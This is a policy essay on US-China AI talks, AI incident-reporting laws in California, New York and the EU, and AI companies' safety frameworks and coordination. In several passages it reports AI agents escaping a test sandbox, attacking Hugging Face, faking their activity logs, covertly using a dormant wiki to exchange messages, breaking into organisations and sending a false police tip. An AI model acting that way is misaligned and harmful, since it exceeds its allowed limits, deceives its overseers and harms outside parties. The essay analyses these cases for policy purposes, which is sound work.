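American and Chinese officials held talks about AI in Geneva in May 2024 but produced no joint plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led another AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of the two countries' trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

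Xi then visited Washington, and both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with another exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council called these an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", and said another exchange would take place "in November 2026". The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports, but the Chinese statement still used "AI".

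The lack of a definition of an incident matters more than the names. Chinese regulators treat banned political content as a security problem, but American officials would hardly want an alert about it. American officials would want to hear about an AI agent attacking a payment network, which Chinese officials might consider too sensitive to share.

On 10 November, Bessent added that the governments would share methods for testing advanced models and have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

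Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips. Xi said the countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so a body like the one the Venice scientists wanted is unlikely while he is president.

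The next AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN, but it is unclear whether it took place. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a military working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and that another on unsafe encounters at sea and in the air met in Shanghai two weeks later.

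Even an established line can fail. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence ministers. An AI channel that is part of the trade negotiations has the advantage that senior officials already talk regularly, but it could stop working if those negotiations broke down.

If an American model copied itself onto computers rented from a Chinese cloud company, US officials who wanted the copies switched off would have to tell Chinese officials how to recognise the model and which accounts it was using. Those details might help Chinese intelligence steal the model. Chinese officials might suspect that the warning was an excuse to find out about a Chinese company's customers. The two sides could reduce this mistrust by agreeing beforehand on what an alert must contain, naming the officials who would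 receive it, and testing the communication line regularly.

They would also need to agree on when to send an alert. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that the China-US AI dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. If both countries required similar capability tests, a result above an agreed threshold could trigger an alert before anyone was hurt. Developers would then have to give officials their test results, which most Chinese companies still keep private.

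## Incident-reporting laws passed before a crisis

Before any AI catastrophe had occurred, California, New York and the European Union passed laws that require AI developers to report certain failures to officials. In March 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found no significant legislative initiative on AI incident reporting in the United States. California passed a law, SB 53, eighteen months later. But legislators have to win over more opponents when there has been no disaster, and the Californians gave up most of an earlier bill to get SB 53. The effect of those concessions became clear in summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and state officials said SB 53 did not require the company to report it.

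### The bill that Newsom vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener's first attempt was Senate Bill 1047, in 2024. It covered models that took at least 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the bill's requirements. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole system down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Independent auditors would have checked compliance, and a new state board would have kept the rules up to date. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

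A developer could have been fined if its model killed someone, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger. The maximum fine would have been 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first offence, and 30 per cent for a repeat. For a model that took $300 million of computing to train, those maximums would have been $30 million and $90 million.

The reporting duty was also broad. A developer would have had to report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt. A model acting in a way no user had asked for would have counted, as would the failure of an important safeguard, if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

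OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied regardless of where people used a model. But he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His point about size is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the veto well, because the law he signed a year later has the same computing threshold and puts its main duties on fewer companies.

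### What SB 53 left out

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a working group on frontier models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group's June 2025 report recommended more openness about safety practices, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and an incident-reporting system that would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users.

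Wiener built SB 53 on those recommendations. This probably helped the bill, because opponents could no longer dismiss the idea as science fiction without dismissing the governor's own experts. Anthropic and a large coalition of unions and campaign groups backed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other business groups opposed it or demanded changes.

The Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to none in May 2025, and the Assembly passed an amended version by 45 to 7 in September, as the California Legislature records. In between, the bill lost a good deal:

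- independent audits, which would have begun in 2030
- the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers
- whistleblower protection for contractors
- the duty to report certain incidents before they cause harm
- nine-tenths of the maximum penalty, which fell from $10 million to $1 million

The amendments also raised the annual revenue at which the stricter duties begin from $100 million to $500 million. The bill became tougher in one respect, because the definition of a catastrophe changed from more than 100 deaths in the July version to more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in the final law. The final law does not include SB 1047's shutdown requirement, its ban on risky releases or its checks on computing customers.

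In KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Wiener defends the compromise, saying he had worked with Newsom on a meaningful bill that the governor would sign. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough". ARI, an advocacy group, complains that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

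Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues for limiting the law to disclosure and reporting, which leave developers room to experiment while the state builds rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. This is a good argument against early technical rules, but not against a reporting duty, since the reports would help show which risks are real.

Legislators also proposed separate bills on auditing. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors.

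### Why reports go to an emergency office

Earlier versions of SB 53 would have required developers to report incidents to the attorney general. The September amendments redirected the reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, probably because that office already runs the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, where state agencies, federal officials and companies share warnings and coordinate responses to cyberattacks. The center now hosts the portal where developers and the public can report AI incidents. Companies may also be more candid with emergency responders than with a prosecutor.

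The statute, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces, requires only four things in a report: the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. The office must review every report from a developer and may pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. From January 2027 it must also publish an anonymised yearly summary. Because the law covers only five to eight companies, that summary may have to be very vague to keep them anonymous.

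The office is less able to act on what it learns. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. It might also learn of the most urgent incidents late. The 24-hour warning in those cases goes to any suitable authority, such as the police, and the developer still has 15 days to report to the emergency office. The office could therefore hear about an incident two weeks after a local police department does.

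Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the office a confidential summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The office can therefore learn about a dangerous model before the public has heard of it, but only if the developer recognises the danger.

California also prepared for federal action. Its emergency office can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as SB 53, and developers can then follow that rule instead. A developer that chooses the federal rule and violates it also violates state law.

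### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. As in California, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. The law gives large frontier developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

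New York's and California's laws also differ in who receives incident reports. According to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), New York created a new agency, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the law. DIGIT can therefore follow up a worrying report itself, while California's emergency office would have to ask the attorney general to do so. Companies may be warier of DIGIT for the same reason.

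Illinois legislators have worked on their own frontier AI bill, SB 315, but The Future Society lists only California, New York and the EU as requiring AI incident reporting.

### How Europe wrote its rules

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires providers of these models to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The Act left details such as the number of days allowed for reporting to a later code of practice, which developers could follow to show that they were complying.

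The European Commission's AI Office opened the drafting of the code in September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and other groups. Independent experts chaired four working groups, and Yoshua Bengio led the one on technical ways to reduce risk. The chairs wrote a draft, collected written comments, discussed them in meetings and rewrote the text. They went through three drafts before publishing the final code in July 2025, about two months late.

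Everyone could comment on the code, but the chairs also held separate workshops with the companies that would have to follow it. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this gave the industry a privileged position. The workshops had a practical purpose, since a developer knows whether its engineers can carry out a particular test, but developers could also use them to argue that an expensive test was impossible.

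Civil-society groups objected most to the third draft, which moved threats to fundamental rights, such as large-scale discrimination, to a list of risks that developers only had to consider. Reporters Without Borders left the process because it thought the code did too little to protect reliable information. Technology companies complained that the drafts went beyond the Act, particularly on outside testing and copyright. Meta refused to sign the final version, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the full code.

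The final code still calls for outside evaluators to test the riskiest models, with some exceptions. Europe may have kept this provision because the Act was already in force, so companies were arguing about how to comply with it. In California, they could still hope to keep the bill from becoming law.

The code also sets the missing deadlines. A signatory has two days from learning of its model's involvement to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

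Since enforcement began in August 2026, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it. In the spring, Anthropic had come under pressure to let EU institutions use its Claude Mythos model. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the new powers would ensure access if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

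### One incident under three laws

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What counts | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic damage, plus dangerous deception of the developer | Safety incidents that the law defines | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment, and serious cybersecurity breaches |
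| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in urgent cases | DIGIT | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
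| Independent investigation | Not required | Not guaranteed | Not required |

Suppose an unreleased model escapes from a test of its programming skills and enters a water company's control system. It changes several settings, and engineers restore them within a day. Nobody falls ill, but the repairs cost $3 million. The developer discovers three weeks later that its model was responsible.

In California the developer would probably not have to report this incident, because nobody was hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion. It would still have to report if the model had deceived it to get around the monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. If the altered water had injured even one person, the event would count as a loss of control, and the developer would have to report it within 15 days of discovering it.

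New York will give developers only 72 hours to report an incident, but a developer must first decide that the event is serious enough to qualify, which could take its lawyers longer than writing the report.

In Europe, the duties in Article 55 apply only once a developer has placed a model on the market, so the developer might have no duties to the AI Office for this model. If it had already released the model, it would probably have five days to report a cybersecurity breach. The two-day limit would not apply, because the engineers reversed the disruption.

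None of these reporting duties requires the developer to warn the water company's customers. The maximum fines also differ. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in Europe, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California.

### What happened after the Hugging Face attack

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California emergency office, told legislators on 10 August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reports. According to KQED, this was because nobody had died or been injured and because the law excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running.

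The law's text makes the second reason less certain. The exclusion appears only in the category for models that deceive their developer, and it covers evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability, not deception. Outside investigators later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could argue that the faking was reportable if it also materially increased catastrophic risk. Snow testified before the investigators published their findings, but the office later defended the narrow reading, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

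Legislators seem to have expected the reporting duty to cover more than it does. In a 2025 summary published by the California State Senate, the bill's backers gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what developers would report. They did not mention that a loss of control counts only if someone is hurt. By the August hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), from the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarised the duty as one to report incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

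Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right about the duty to report, because it included dangerous behaviour that had not yet hurt anyone. However, OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. It is much harder to say whether the bill would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, says the state could have started setting up mandatory audits, but an audit might not have found the flaw the agents used.

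OpenAI notified the EU authorities, which was a better result than in California, but it doesn't prove that the European duty works. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that, according to OpenAI, the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released, so it may have fallen outside Article 55. The company may have judged it safer to report than to argue about the law with a regulator that could soon impose large fines.

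TNW's title refers to a separate incident, in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Outside researchers discovered the activity. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the incident but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company acted "without undue delay". The incident involved no theft or measurable harm, and TNW points out that the code has no obvious deadline for reporting a model that misbehaves without causing damage.

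California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so a company can still face questions about an incident it had no duty to report. But officials can only investigate incidents they have heard about. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

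The attack changed OpenAI's position. On 22 August the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training and evaluation, and to strengthen the law's cybersecurity requirements, according to the technology blogger Alex Goryachev. The privacy committee scheduled a hearing for 27 October to review how the law was working.

### GovAI's proposed repairs

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the AI governance think tank GovAI, proposes seven changes to the American state laws and the EU regime. Two of them would cover most of what the current laws missed, by requiring developers to report near-misses as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. With both changes, the invented water incident would be reportable everywhere, whether or not the model was on sale.

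Kara wants more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to the developer responsible. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests. During a gap like that, a victim doesn't know which developer to contact. Kara also wants the rules to specify which data a developer must preserve, since ordinary logs may not be enough if agents can falsify them.

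Serious enough incidents and near-misses would then lead to an independent investigation. The inquiries into the Hugging Face attack were voluntary, and OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine. After an investigation, developers would have to plan how to fix the failures, officials would check that they had carried out the plan, and the lessons would be shared with the whole industry. This is probably the most valuable proposal and the most expensive. California's justice department expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year for its work under SB 53. A body that could reconstruct what hundreds of agents did over several days would need far more money, as well as specialists that developers also want to hire.

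The last proposal is to test safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reports.

### Incidents that frontier laws miss

All three regimes select models by the computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang argue that this is the wrong test for AI agents, because the danger comes from what people allow them to do. They would look at how independently an agent acts, where people use it and what tools it controls. A modest model with access to a company's bank account could do more damage than a powerful one that only answers questions.

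In Matias and Zhang's most worrying example, University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. Developers usually can't see what users do with a model that anyone can download, so they have nothing to report. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties to apply all along the supply chain, including to companies that build products on a model and organisations that use those products.

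The EU has partly done this. Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, as A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains. This duty could cover a hospital or recruitment product built on a modest model, though the EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems.

Companies resist wider reporting duties. The industry's main objection to another California bill, on AI in critical infrastructure, apparently disappeared once the bill's incident-reporting system was removed, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

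### Too many reports, and too many lawyers

The simplest objection to broad reporting duties is that officials would receive so many trivial reports that they would overlook the serious ones. The lack of an agreed definition adds to the problem. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on what counts as an AI incident as of July 2025. Its own working definition covers events that caused or could have caused harm, which, read literally, could include almost any wrong answer from a chatbot.

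A narrower definition might produce very few reports. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations, as its employee Kyla Guru testified in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). An agency could easily handle three reports, but the figure covers only one company and one kind of event, and Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions in October. Even so, a duty to report only cases where a model leaves its authorised environment would be far easier to manage than a duty to report every error.

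Companies' legal caution is a difficult obstacle to incident reporting. A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that the same details would help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. A lawyer may therefore advise engineers to write as little as possible, or to avoid concluding that an incident has happened. Avoiding that conclusion can delay a report, because deadlines usually run from discovery. In Hoefer's example, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company detected it in late September, so a 15-day deadline would not have started until about two months after the tip.

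SB 53 gives companies modest protection by exempting their incident reports from the state's public records law, but the attorney general can still fine the companies. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting developers from liability arising from reporting, while punishing those that misreport deliberately or negligently.

American aviation has had a similar arrangement since the 1970s. Pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. An AI law could likewise bar officials from using a company's prompt, honest report to fine it, while still letting injured people sue over the harm.

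## What AI companies plan alone and what they plan with others

Reporting laws apply once something has gone wrong. Before that, companies do most of the planning themselves, deciding what to test for, when to hold a model back and how much to tell one another. Their plans for their own models have become long and detailed, but their plans with other organisations are much less so, partly because a company that prepares alone can fall behind its rivals and partly because competition law limits what rivals may agree on.

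### What a safety framework commits a company to

The leading American developers already publish frontier safety frameworks of the kind proposed for China. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets thresholds for four kinds of model:

- one that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons
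- one that could stand in for the few experts able to develop new weapons of that kind
- one that people rely on so heavily, and give so much access, that it could commit sabotage with catastrophic results later
- one that could automate or dramatically speed up research, which for now means research on AI itself

The research threshold is especially hard to measure, and Anthropic concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause. Doubling the speed would take much more than doubling the yearly gain, because two years of progress would have to fit into one. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods in a year, the combined gain is 3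 × 3 = 9. At double the speed, it would be 9 × 9 = 81.

For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against weapons misuse, but only recommends the much stronger security that would keep well-funded attackers from stealing the most dangerous models. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the danger from its models and explains why it is continuing. The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" normally make the final decision. Outside review is required only if a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report omits important information, or if the company's trustees ask for it.

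Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) presents its case as a chain of claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It also includes a review in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, assesses the argument. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic also keeps a roadmap of goals that it treats as public targets, and it grades its own progress on them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one goal three months early, with an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards.

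OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model rated "high" in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one rated "critical" also needs them during development. These ratings prompted OpenAI to announce on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased Astra model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. But a sympathetic critic points out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

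Companies can also rewrite these policies whenever they like. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but Anthropic and OpenAI use separate, narrower documents for that. Officials can enforce only those documents, so the companies alone enforce their more ambitious policies. OpenAI (2026) kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the Californian and European rules, and in May published a Frontier Governance Framework to cover the rules themselves. According to thezvi, Nathan Calvin of Encode complains that Anthropic's equivalent contains nothing binding about models the company uses internally.

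### The coordination gap

AI companies' frameworks mostly concern prevention. A December 2024 article in Tech Policy Press found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all lacked detailed plans for a serious incident after a model's release. According to the article, a company could respond by blocking users, limiting how often people can use the model, disabling some of its features, barring it from certain uses or withdrawing it altogether. A company needs to decide beforehand who may take each step, especially because withdrawing a model could interrupt the work of a hospital that relies on it.

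Anthropic's current policy still does not name an agency, cloud company or hospital to call. It comes closest in its plan for models that could help develop new weapons, where Anthropic promises to suggest ways for policymakers to detect and respond to the most worrying threats. The company may well have a private emergency contact list, but a cloud company or health ministry that has not seen the list cannot plan around it.

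Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that this omission is typical. The paper compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with arrangements for nuclear accidents, epidemics and attacks on infrastructure. It finds that each company has triggers for its own decisions, but that companies, governments and infrastructure operators have no shared terms for failures that cross from one field to another, no agreed way to escalate warnings, and no knowledge of what the others would do. For instance, the paper says they have not agreed whether a model that escapes but fails to improve itself is an emergency.

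Other fields agreed in advance on when to report emergencies and how to grade their severity. Governments must report certain disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization within a fixed time, and the nuclear industry grades accidents on a common scale, so engineers in one country can understand a warning from another.

Mengesha's paper makes a conceptual argument and does not systematically audit the frameworks. Mengesha writes that the companies have made "firm pre-commitments to halt", citing Anthropic's 2023 policy, which was out of date by the time the paper appeared. The mistake strengthens Mengesha's case, because even the companies' internal commitments were less firm than Mengesha assumed.

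### Why a company might not prepare alone

Mengesha blames the gap on a collective-action problem. Everyone benefits from a better emergency response, but whoever builds it pays for it. A small example with invented numbers shows how this works.

Suppose companies A and B can each spend 6 to prepare for an AI crisis by keeping staff on call and rehearsing shutdowns with cloud companies. Each company's preparation makes an industry-wide disaster less damaging, which is worth 4 to A and 4 to B.

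| | B prepares | B does not prepare |
|---|---|---|
| **A prepares** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −2, B gets 4 |
| **A does not prepare** | A gets 4, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B prepares, A gets 4 by doing nothing and 2 by preparing. If B does nothing, A gets 0 by doing nothing and loses 2 by preparing. A therefore does better by doing nothing whatever B chooses, and the same is true for B. Both do nothing and get 0, when each would have got 2 if both had prepared. The public would also have been safer, but the table doesn't include that benefit.

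The companies can solve this problem by binding themselves in advance. Suppose each deposits 3 with a public authority and loses the money if it fails to prepare. If the other company prepares, doing nothing now yields 4 − 3 = 1, which is less than the 2 from preparing. If the other does nothing, doing nothing yields −3, which is worse than the −2 from preparing. Preparing is therefore better in both cases, as it would be with any deposit above 2. But if only one company makes a deposit, it will prepare and end up with −2 while its rival does nothing and gets 4, so neither will sign unless the agreement takes effect only when both have signed.

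Mengesha proposes a similar system, a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would choose scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for responding to them. Each plan would cover what would make the organisation act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and contradictions between the plans. Companies that filed good plans might find it easier to win government contracts, and those that failed to act on theirs could forfeit a bond.

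Mengesha also suggests that openness might be enough without legal commitments. It would not be enough in the example above, because A still does better by doing nothing even if it knows that B will prepare. Openness helps if the companies would rather prepare together than exploit each other, perhaps because they fear public anger after a disaster, but each doubts that the other will do its part. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people who wanted to cooperate stopped investing once they were unsure where the threshold for catastrophe was. AI companies probably have some desire to cooperate and some to exploit each other. A registry without penalties would be worth trying because it is cheap, but Mengesha acknowledges that companies could file impressive plans that they had neither the staff nor the intention to carry out.

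### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

The best-known attempt by an AI company to bind itself unilaterally lasted less than two and a half years. In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained the promise, but Anthropic removed it when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026.

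The company's explanation closely follows the payoff table. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Chief science officer Jared Kaplan said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Firstpost reports. Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety. A board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

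The policy replaces them with promises that depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has a model that crosses the research threshold and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match them. The policy requires no delay in the case between these two, a close race with at least one careless rival. That case is the most likely. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei himself says leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

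Critics reply that a promise of this kind requires nothing of the company that makes it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by a software engineer, dismisses an earlier Anthropic offer to slow down if every rival did as "a pledge that never has to be kept". The timing of the February rewrite also looks bad. Two weeks before it, Anthropic (2026) had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached one of the old policy's thresholds for AI research. There is no proof that this caused the change, but Anthropic dropped the promise when it was closest to having to act on it.

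The defence has some merit too. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic did not weaken any existing protections, and that the new Risk Reports give outsiders more information than before. Competition also affected OpenAI, which reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025).

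Anthropic has since slowed down several times, though no pledge required it. Amodei says it held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. On 30 November he announced that the company had postponed the start of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

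The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. It accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The public therefore got better evidence of this safety measure through investor law than through Anthropic's safety policy.

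### Shared warnings and early access for defenders

Companies cooperate more easily when it doesn't slow them down. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people misusing them, and worrying new capabilities. If one company discovers a way around its safeguards, the same method often works on a competitor's model, so a warning helps the recipient and takes the sender little effort. The agreement binds only the members, and a hospital that depends on one of their models has no right to the warning.

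A model that is good at finding software flaws can help attackers break in or help defenders make repairs, so an AI company may give defenders access first. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave its unreleased Mythos model to companies that build or protect widely used software. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to about 40 other organisations. According to Anthropic, the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

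That figure comes from the company itself. Finding a flaw also protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix, as WannaCry showed. Still, Glasswing is one of the few cases in which AI companies and their potential victims prepared together for a specific danger before it became widespread. Rivals took part because they all depended on the same software.

The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. OpenAI planned to widen access to its stronger cyber tools gradually through a programme called Daybreak.

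In both programmes the developer chooses who gets early access. Choosing large software companies makes sense because one fix by Microsoft protects millions of customers, but a water company with old, custom-built controls may depend on software that no partner maintains. Foreign governments can also be left out, which is why the European Commission was pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos that spring. If a public body chose the participants, it could at least publish its criteria and hear appeals from those it turned away.

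### Agreeing to slow down

Coordinating the pace of AI development could give everyone more time, which sharing warnings does not do. Employees of AI companies called for such coordination in an open letter in July 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents might take over much of the internet.

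Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk also responded favourably.

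In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a race for market share is dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A speed limit tends to keep companies in their current order, so the leader gives up less than it appears to. The proposal may still be right, but this is a good reason for someone other than the leader to set the limit.

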